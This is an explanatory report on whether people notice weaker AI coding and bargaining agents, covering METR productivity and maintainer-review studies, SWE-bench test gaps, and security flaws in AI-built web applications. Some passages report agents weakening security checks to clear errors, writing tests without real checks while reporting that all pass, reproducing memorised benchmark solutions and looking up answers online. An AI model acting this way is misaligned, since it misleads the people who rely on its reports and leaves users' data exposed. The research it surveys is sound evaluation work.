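The average price was $20.05, so using the stronger model earned a seller about 13% more and saved a buyer about 12%. In one case Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because they come from completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

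Participants' ratings hardly reflected these differences. The fairness scores were almost identical, but the scale may have hidden a difference because it ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If the two ends stood for seller and buyer, an Opus agent's gains in one role would have largely cancelled out its gains in the other when the scores were averaged. The satisfaction scores do not have this problem, but they are imprecise. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.70 points, which is compatible with both no difference and a noticeable preference for Opus.

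### Seventeen out of twenty-eight

Before learning which market was real, participants ranked their results in all four from best to worst. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result.

Seventeen of the 28 people (61%) preferred the better agent's result, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 76%. If all 28 had been guessing, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have occurred about 35% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with guessing, but also with a weak ability to tell the results apart. The split is about 1.9 times as likely if people prefer the better agent's result 60% of the time as it is if they guess, which is hardly evidence either way.

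The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a weak ability to notice worse service. If the true share were 60%, only about 15% of experiments with 28 people would give a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 194 people. Anthropic writes that people with weaker models did not notice their disadvantage, but rankings from 28 people are not enough to tell whether they did.

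Participants' rankings of the results also reflect what they wanted, not only whether they noticed that one agent did better. More deals are not always better. Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. Someone might notice that Opus got higher prices and still prefer the market in which Haiku found a book they wanted.

However, the participants saw the alternatives side by side, which most people who delegate to an agent don't. With only one result, they would probably have found it harder to tell whether the agent had done well.

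### What bargaining can show about code

A weaker agent should be harder to notice when it writes code than when it sells something. The bike's owner could see the whole outcome, $38, and lacked only the $65 figure to compare it with. Someone who receives code from an agent often has no comparison either, and also can't see part of the outcome.

Other differences make worse work easier to notice. A program that crashes is visibly bad without any comparison. Delegators can also try the work and ask for changes, which Project Deal did not allow. And the gap between a working booking page and a broken one is much larger than two or three dollars on a second-hand item. Project Deal therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people can fail to clearly notice a moderate loss even when it is visible. It does not estimate how often they overlook a vulnerability or a badly structured program.

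A second bargaining experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), measured people's preferences after they had tried all the alternatives. In groups of three, 243 people played three trading games, each with access to a different form of help from the same AI model. An "Advisor" proposed trades, a "Coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "Delegate" acted for the player. The Advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants and the Delegate of 19%, but only access to the Delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. Players often changed or ignored suggestions from the Advisor and the Coach that would have created more value for the group.

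This doesn't prove that they misjudged the Delegate. Some of the benefit went to other players, and there was only suggestive evidence that the people who used it gained individually. Players may also have valued control for its own sake. If so, people's preference for one form of assistance is a poor guide to its results, even when they fully understand those results.

### How developers misjudged their own speed

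The best-known experiment on programmers' impressions concerns speed, not code quality, and its result is now dated. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

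Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The measured times were the developers' own records of how long they had worked on each task, so they had the data to contradict their general impression. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. They predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, but not what difference AI would make. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

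One possible reason is that work with AI felt easier. One developer said it took less effort, although another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. People may mistake easier work for faster work, or they may want the tool even though it is slower.

None of this shows that the developers misjudged the quality of the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of generated code. Becker and colleagues found the submitted work similar in quality with and without AI. Changes after a colleague's review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate study, METR examined quality more directly by having project maintainers review agents' code.

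### Why the newer estimates are uncertain

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data no longer gave a reliable signal. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

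The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. METR (2026) considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup, and believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. Pay was also lower, at $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have made developers choosier about tasks. Some also found it hard to report their hours because they did other work while an agent was running.

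The 2025 slowdown is therefore no guide to current tools. The finding about impressions may have held for longer, but nobody has repeated it. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own from 2025, that had compared people's self-reported gains with their measured gains, using the same metric for both.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work to themselves or their team, the median gains were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected speed to increase more than value, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. By one way of counting, that person works 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, even if the website has little value.

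There are reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people claimed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. They could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

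InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools improved over that time. Developers may have grown used to AI and stopped comparing their week with one of fully manual work, but the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people.

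Faster work by one person can also make more work for others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised coding productivity, but that reviews took longer and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. The code may have been worse, or reviewers may have examined it more strictly. In either case, developers who count only their own hours would miss the extra work for their colleagues.

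### What activity logs add

Logs don't depend on people's memory. For *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from October 2022 to October 2024 on 800 devices that ran programming tools made by JetBrains. Half of the devices' users had taken up the company's AI assistant, and the other half never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI.

Of those surveyed, 82.3% thought AI had made them more productive, while 48.4% thought the quality of their code had improved and 9.7% thought it had declined. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed rose by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions rose by 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. But half of the respondents believed that AI had not changed how often they edited their code.

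Developers seem not to have noticed this change, but the survey and the logs covered separately recruited groups, so nobody can check whether the people who reported no change were deleting more. The AI users may also have been unusually active programmers to begin with, and some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT in a browser.

The comparison is weaker still for quality. Sergeyuk and colleagues approximated quality by counting how often developers started a debugger, a tool for running a program step by step to find a fault. The count showed no trend among AI users and fell by 0.46 sessions a month among the others. More debugging may indicate either more defects or more care. A developer who pastes an error message into a chatbot may also never open the debugger, even though the program has the same fault.

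More fundamentally, the number of debugging sessions doesn't capture faults that nobody notices, because people generally start a debugger when they have noticed or suspected a problem. The number could therefore stay the same whether quality held steady or undetected faults increased. The logs also predate the wide use of coding agents, when AI assistants mainly completed lines and answered questions.

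### When users did notice

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse, and they were right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and an instruction to write more briefly had harmed its coding, lowering scores on one evaluation by 3%.

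These users could compare the agent with how it had worked a few weeks before, and there were a great many of them. If each person can tell better from worse only 60% of the time, the majority of 1,000 people will still almost always be right, as long as their errors are independent. A person judging an agent alone can't rely on a majority. Even with many reports, Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish them from the usual variation in complaints, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

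People reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, all of which appear while the agent is working. The bug behind these symptoms had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as Anthropic's tests, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm its cause.

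## How often does code that passes its tests fail an expert's review?

A test suite is a stricter check than most users can make by hand. It tries many inputs within seconds, including unusual ones few people would think of, and the agent's confident summary doesn't affect the result. Comparing test results with experienced reviewers' verdicts shows how much even a test suite misses.

### How tests grade a code change

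The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the rest already pass and check that the change hasn't broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, known as SWE-bench Verified.

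The project's own programmers wrote the tests, usually with their own repair in mind, so another repair can go wrong in ways they had no reason to check. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue concerned escape(), a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses into links and depends on the output of escape(), so a complete repair has to deal with both. The tests check only the output of escape(), so a change that neglects urlize() passes all of them.

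*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes "coverage gaps", where no test runs the affected code, from "semantic blind spots", where a test runs it but accepts a result that is only superficially right. The tests for the tennis club's page would have a coverage gap if none of them cancelled a booking. They would have a semantic blind spot if one cancelled a booking and checked that a confirmation appeared, but not that the hour was free again.

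Earlier researchers counted how often such gaps let wrong code through. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 changes by an agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. It also cites an analysis of three systems, in which an average of 7.8% of the passing changes were incorrect. These figures cover only incorrect behaviour, and the people responsible for a project require more than correct behaviour before they accept a change.

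### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The pull requests addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work.

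METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or an AI had written each change. This matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing if the change was AI-generated and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers may still have guessed the source from the style of the code.

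Asking for a decision on every change also avoids a problem with ordinary merge records, which include rejections that are weak evidence about the code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes by agents and found that 17.3% had sat inactive for a long time and 5.9% had been passed over for another change.

Expert reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without identifying them as such. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

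### Adjusting for the reviewers' strictness

METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Its two published gaps imply that, on average across the five models, the agents' changes passed the tests in about 58 tasks out of 100 and the maintainers accepted about 23. (METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected.) The raw gap is 58 − 23 = 35 percentage points. To adjust for the human baseline, METR divides the maintainers' figure by 0.68, which gives 23 / 0.68 ≈ 34. The test figure stays at 58 because all the human changes pass the tests. The adjusted gap is 58 − 34 = 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

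Maintainers accepted about 40% of the 58 passing changes outright, or 59% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

The division assumes that the maintainers wrongly reject good work from agents as often as good work from humans, and that they never accept bad work. If they sometimes accept bad work, 34 is too high and the true gap is larger. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, which by itself would allow an adjusted gap of 15 to 29 points, and even 15 points is substantial. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty in the baseline.

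Another of METR's measures suggests that fussiness over the last details doesn't fully explain the gap. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how far each change had come towards being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes scored 80% or more. If 80% counts as a pass, the pass rates from tests and maintainers still differ by 23.8 percentage points before any adjustment.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

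### Why the maintainers refused passing code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change solved the issue but broke other code. The most serious was that the change did not properly solve the issue, even though it had passed every test.

The mix of problems changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. For the tennis club, the kind of problem matters more than the total, because a core failure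 might affect people who book a court, while an unconventional function name won't.

METR does not claim that the refusals show the models were incapable of acceptable work, because better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises the code in response to a reviewer's comments. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed tests, but they lacked the automatic checks they normally use because they were reviewing changes to an old version of the code. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

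The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the results give little basis for predicting how later models would do. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

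METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller, earlier study with a starker result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the human programmers' tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes by hand and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, though, which is too few to rule out that half of all passing changes would be ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The agent's work still had value, because METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change acceptable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers took for these tasks. The tasks were also much larger than those in the 2026 study, with human solutions averaging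 over 500 lines, compared with about 17.

### Results on the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with newer models. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their standards into grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that passes every blocker gets a weighted share of the remaining points. Tests check behaviour, while a language model grades qualities such as readability.

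One task shows how working code can fail review. The agent had to create a function, LOG_WARNING(), and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and the others directly to the error output, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING() to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

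In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that in October, on larger tasks with stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The same models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. That version gives zero to any run that unfairly looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

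These numbers can't be used to update METR's gap, because the tasks are deliberately difficult and the score is not the share of acceptable solutions. That share must be at least as high as the score, since no solution can earn more than full marks, so Opus 5.5 failed at least one blocker in at most 54.5% of its attempts. A developer of coding agents also has a commercial interest in how people measure them. Even so, the results suggest that strong models of late 2026 still write code that maintainers would send back, at least on hard tasks.

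Cognition gives particular weight to "thoroughness", meaning that an agent should infer requirements the user hasn't stated. In one example, a user asks the agent to fix a bug in one part of a program, and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part. An agent that fixes only the first has done what the user asked, and a user who tries the program will see that the reported bug is gone.

### From visible examples to additional tests

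The changes in METR's study addressed precise issues, but people who delegate work often start with a vague idea. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 whole projects from short, incomplete requests. Each project was based on existing open-source software, so the researchers knew what the finished program should do. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The simulated user answered from a fixed list of requirements and could also give one or two worked examples for each feature.

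Peng and colleagues then ran three sets of test cases: the visible examples, the full set of cases adapted from the original software's tests (including those examples), and additional cases for boundary values, heavy loads and unusual combinations. They confirmed that the original software passed every additional case.

| Model | Visible examples passed | Original tests passed | Additional tests passed |
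|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.5% | 41.4% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3% | 42.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0% | 30.7% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.8% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.0% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

GPT-5.5 leads on the visible examples and Claude Opus 4.8 leads on the additional tests, so someone who compared the two models only by the examples would have picked the one that did worse on the harder cases. Part of the drop in pass rates was expected, because the researchers wrote the additional tests to be difficult. But the two leading models' pass rates already fall by 7 or 8 points between the examples and the original tests. The real difference between seen and unseen cases is larger, because the original tests include the examples.

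The percentages count test cases, not projects. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every case. Missing information explains some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.8's questions uncovered 69.6% of the requirements left out of the request, and an agent is unlikely to meet a requirement it doesn't know about. In a smaller trial, four of the six models did best when they had the complete requirements from the start. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since appeared.

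### When tests reject good work

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the task did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description left out.

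In one task, the agent had to update a tool that draws program diagrams so that it could read Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests load a helper function by the name the human programmer gave it, get_annotation, so an agent that solved the problem perfectly but chose another name would fail before the tests checked its work. In another task, the human programmer's change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The task describes only one, but the tests check all three.

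The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are to be expected. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found far fewer such errors when its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failed change in only one of the 27 tasks, and correcting for this hardly altered the gap. METR did not choose those changes at random either, so the true rate remains uncertain.

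OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It mostly discusses tests that are too strict or descriptions that are too vague, but some tests were too lax and let incomplete work pass. AI-assisted review named this as the problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and human engineers named it as the most common problem in 9.4%. OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in blaming the test when its model fails. However, the earlier audit also reported evidence that models' scores may be too high. GPT-5.2 could reproduce the human solution to a task from a short hint, which suggests that it had seen the solution in training. If so, a pass may show only that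 the model remembered the repair.

### Judging with less than a test suite

Despite these errors, tests help identify unacceptable work. In the example of 100 tasks from METR's study, 66 of the agents' changes would be unacceptable after the adjustment, compared with 24 of the 58 that passed the tests, or 41%. Part of this difference follows from METR's assumption that every change that failed the tests was unacceptable.

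The secretary of the tennis club has no such tests. Booking a court for Tuesday at six tests only one input, and the secretary has no particular reason to try the inputs most likely to fail. After asking for a new date format, nobody rechecks the whole page to see whether anything else broke, which is what the second group of tests in SWE-bench would do. If tests written by a project's own programmers miss core failures, a few minutes of clicking should miss more of them.

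The 41% is not an estimate for the booking page, though, because maintainers refuse code for reasons a small club may never care about, and the secretary can send work back several times, which did not happen to METR's agents. The secretary also notices things these tests leave out, such as a calendar that is hard to read on a phone. Security is a separate problem, because ordinary tests seldom simulate attacks.

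Users may feel safer when an agent reports that it wrote tests and they all passed. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 80.2% of them, the explicit checks on the result were weak or absent. A test without such a check can still reveal a crash, but it will pass if the program runs without crashing and gives the wrong answer. For the booking page, such a test might submit a booking without checking that it reached the calendar. If the agent reports only that all tests passed, the secretary can't tell whether any of them checked this.

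## How many security flaws does working agent code contain?

A web application can work perfectly for its owner and still hand the owner's data to strangers.

### An application that answers anyone

The service Lovable builds web applications from descriptions in ordinary language. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), these applications run mainly in the visitor's browser and rely on outside services for logins and data storage.

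Suppose the secretary logs in to the tennis club's booking page, and the page requests member 17's details from the database. The request includes a key that identifies the application. The database returns one row, and the secretary sees the right name, telephone number and court times.

Every visitor's browser downloads the key along with the page, so the key is not secret. Row-level security, a set of rules inside the database, should protect the members by determining who may read or change each row of a table. If a rule lets members read only their own row, the database checks every request against the login and refuses access to any other row. Without such a rule, only the member number in the page's request limits the answer to member 17. A stranger can then copy the key, send a request without that number, and receive the whole table. If no rules restrict writing, the stranger can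 also delete bookings or add fake ones.

To notice that a rule is missing, the secretary would have to request somebody else's data in a way the page itself never does.

Palmer reports finding this flaw in Lovable's applications on 20 March 2025. The technical disclosure, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes access using only the public key. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025), a post by Lovable's competitor Superblocks, puts the number of exposed applications at more than 170.

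Lovable disputes the entry. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record, includes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. On that view, the secretary is responsible for row-level security despite probably never having heard of it.

### Rebuilding features that humans got wrong

To measure how often agents make such mistakes, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from more than 20,000 past changes in which programmers had repaired a vulnerability in open-source software. For each suitable repair in a Python project, they took the version from just before the repair and had an AI agent delete the vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, describing what it should do but not the security risk. The coding agent being tested then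 had to write the feature again. The projects averaged 236,000 lines.

The researchers ran two sets of tests on the result. The functional tests come from the project before the repair, when the feature worked but was vulnerable. The security tests come from the repair, because programmers who fix a vulnerability often add tests that will fail if it returns. To confirm that the two sets measure different things, the researchers ran them on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. People also checked every security test and rewrote those that only one particular implementation could pass, the fault OpenAI found in many SWE-bench Verified tests.

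Zhao and colleagues tested three agents on the benchmark's 186 tasks, each with four models from 2025, for a total of 12 settings. The agents received a general reminder to consider security. The open-source SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest share of correct solutions at 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure. About 106 of its solutions worked, and about 84 of those (79.3%) contained the vulnerability. Averaged over all 12 settings, 35% of solutions were correct and 8.4% were both correct and secure.

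One of the insecure solutions was for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write a function that checks a password at login. If an account has no usable password, the safe version runs a dummy check so that every attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately for these accounts. Nobody logging in would notice, but an attacker who times the responses can work out which usernames exist and target those people. This flaw is much milder than an open database, but the benchmark counts any solution that fails its security tests as insecure.

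### Why 79.3% is not a general rate

Every task is in SusVibes because a human programmer once wrote a vulnerable version of that feature. Most requests, like the secretary's request to show the day before the month, offer fewer opportunities for such a mistake. Suppose that one working result in 20 came from a request like those in SusVibes and that the others carried no risk. About 4% of working results would then contain a flaw of this kind (0.05 × 79.3%). If the flaws occurred independently, an application built from 50 working results would still have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

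The figure also doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people. The original programmers would score 100% for correctness and 0% for security, simply because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Other programmers might have done much better with the same requests, but Zhao and colleagues did not test any.

The security tests also cover only the known vulnerability. Tasks have an average of 66.9 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, so a solution that passes every test may still have a different security flaw.

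In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) more closely recreated the situation in which humans made their mistakes. A vulnerability may exist long before anyone repairs it, so they searched each project's history for the change that introduced it. To confirm each match, they used an attack program that had to succeed on the version after the change and fail on the one before. This check and other filters reduced 4,993 known vulnerabilities to 105 tasks, all involving memory errors in C and C++. For example, a program might write beyond the space reserved for a piece of data, which can let an attacker crash the program or take control of it.

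Agents received the same task as the original programmer, at the same point in the project's history. The researchers checked whether each solution behaved like the human version, ran the attack program on it, and looked for new flaws with Semgrep, the scanner from the SWE-chat study. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, was correct on 46.7% of the tasks and both correct and secure on 23.8%, so about half of its correct solutions had the old vulnerability or a new Semgrep warning.

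Chen, Huang and colleagues examined 120 pieces of code flagged by those warnings by hand and judged 49.6% harmless, 11.4% truly vulnerable and the rest risky under certain conditions. These false alarms barely affect the overall result, because only 4.9% of all solutions failed on a warning alone. If half of those were secure, the average rate of correct and secure solutions across the 15 main combinations would rise from 11.6% to about 14%.

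The agents often avoided the mistake the human programmer had made. Nearly half of the tasks came from heap overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Only about 10% of the agents' solutions to these tasks both worked and had the original vulnerability. This doesn't show that agents generally write safer code than programmers do, because the benchmark includes only cases in which the programmer had introduced a vulnerability.

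### Two hundred applications already online

Benchmarks test one feature at a time, but the club's secretary needs a whole application. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 applications that people had built with AI and put online. They searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for traces that Claude Code or Lovable leave in a project. They dropped projects that were trivial, enormous or poorly documented, and kept those in which AI had written the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines. Of the 9,041 applications left, 984 were web applications with a working public address, and the researchers picked 200 of these at random.

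Two AI agents, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application. They produced 11,150 reports, and merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate vulnerabilities. Another agent traced whether an attacker could exploit each one and tried a harmless probe on the live application, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each remaining candidate and counted it only if both considered it exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 56% of the 2,125 candidates.

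To estimate what the audit had missed, two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the reports. They found no new flaws, but with a sample of 20, the audit could still have missed flaws in up to about 15% of the applications.

At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%, 95% confidence interval about 86% to 94%). The average was 5.9 vulnerabilities per application. Deng and colleagues rated 18.5% of the vulnerabilities critical, 47.3% high, about 25% medium and 9.4% low.

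The most common category was broken access control, which includes the Lovable flaw. It affected 64% of the applications, and 77% of these vulnerabilities were in server code, which ordinary visitors never see. Injection, where the program treats a visitor's input as commands, and failures in checking who is logged in were the next most common, each affecting just over half of the applications.

Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per line. Applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, and those with more than 20,000 averaged 12.4. The overall rate was 0.41 per 1,000 lines. SWE-chat reported a similar rate for vibe-coded commits, 0.47, but it counted a scanner's warnings on individual changes, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

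All 200 owners had put their applications online, which is a form of acceptance, so the 91.0% is the share of accepted applications with at least one vulnerability. It isn't the false approval rate, because the sample leaves out applications that people built but decided not to release.

The study has no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, an organisation that tracks weaknesses in web software, in which broken access control affects only 3.74% of applications. They warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data cover different software and come from different methods. The study's four AI audits of the source code, followed by human review, would probably find more flaws than OWASP's methods in human-written applications too.

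The sample also contains only open-source projects made with two tools, and private business software may differ. The researchers counted vulnerabilities, not attacks, so the results don't show how many applications had lost data.

### How the vulnerabilities got there

Deng and colleagues read the vulnerable code, its comments and its history to work out how each flaw arose. They identified eight "failure modes".

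| Failure mode | What happened | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacked a protection that the request had not mentioned | 658 (55.5%) |
| Demo-oriented design | The design put a quick demonstration before safety | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covered some parts of the program but not others | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent got rid of an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
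| User-dependent security | The agent left a necessary step to the user, who did not take it | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations | A temporary gap was still there at release | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code relied on a technical feature that did not exist | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 (0.8%) |

In one case of forgotten obligations, the login code looked up a user by email address and let them in without checking a password. The code included a comment that a password check should follow once the database had a password field, but nobody added the check. The login would have worked as expected for an owner who typed the correct password, but it would also have let in anyone who typed the owner's email address with any password.

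In one case of incomplete propagation, the agent added a key check to a new group of functions in an application but left 11 older functions open. In a case of hallucination, the code called an encryption function that does not exist. The program caught the error and carried on, so it kept storing secrets without effective encryption.

These categories are partly a matter of interpretation. The Lovable flaw could count as a hidden security rule, because customers did not know to ask for it, or as user-dependent security, because the company considered it the customer's job. The count for insecure instructions is probably too low, because the researchers could recognise such an instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments. Some of the cases they missed may be in other rows of the table.

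### Did security improve along with correctness?

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, tests newer models than those in the original SusVibes experiments, using an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with those Compagna (2026) reported in September in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. All six models ran in Claude Code. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

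| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 20% |
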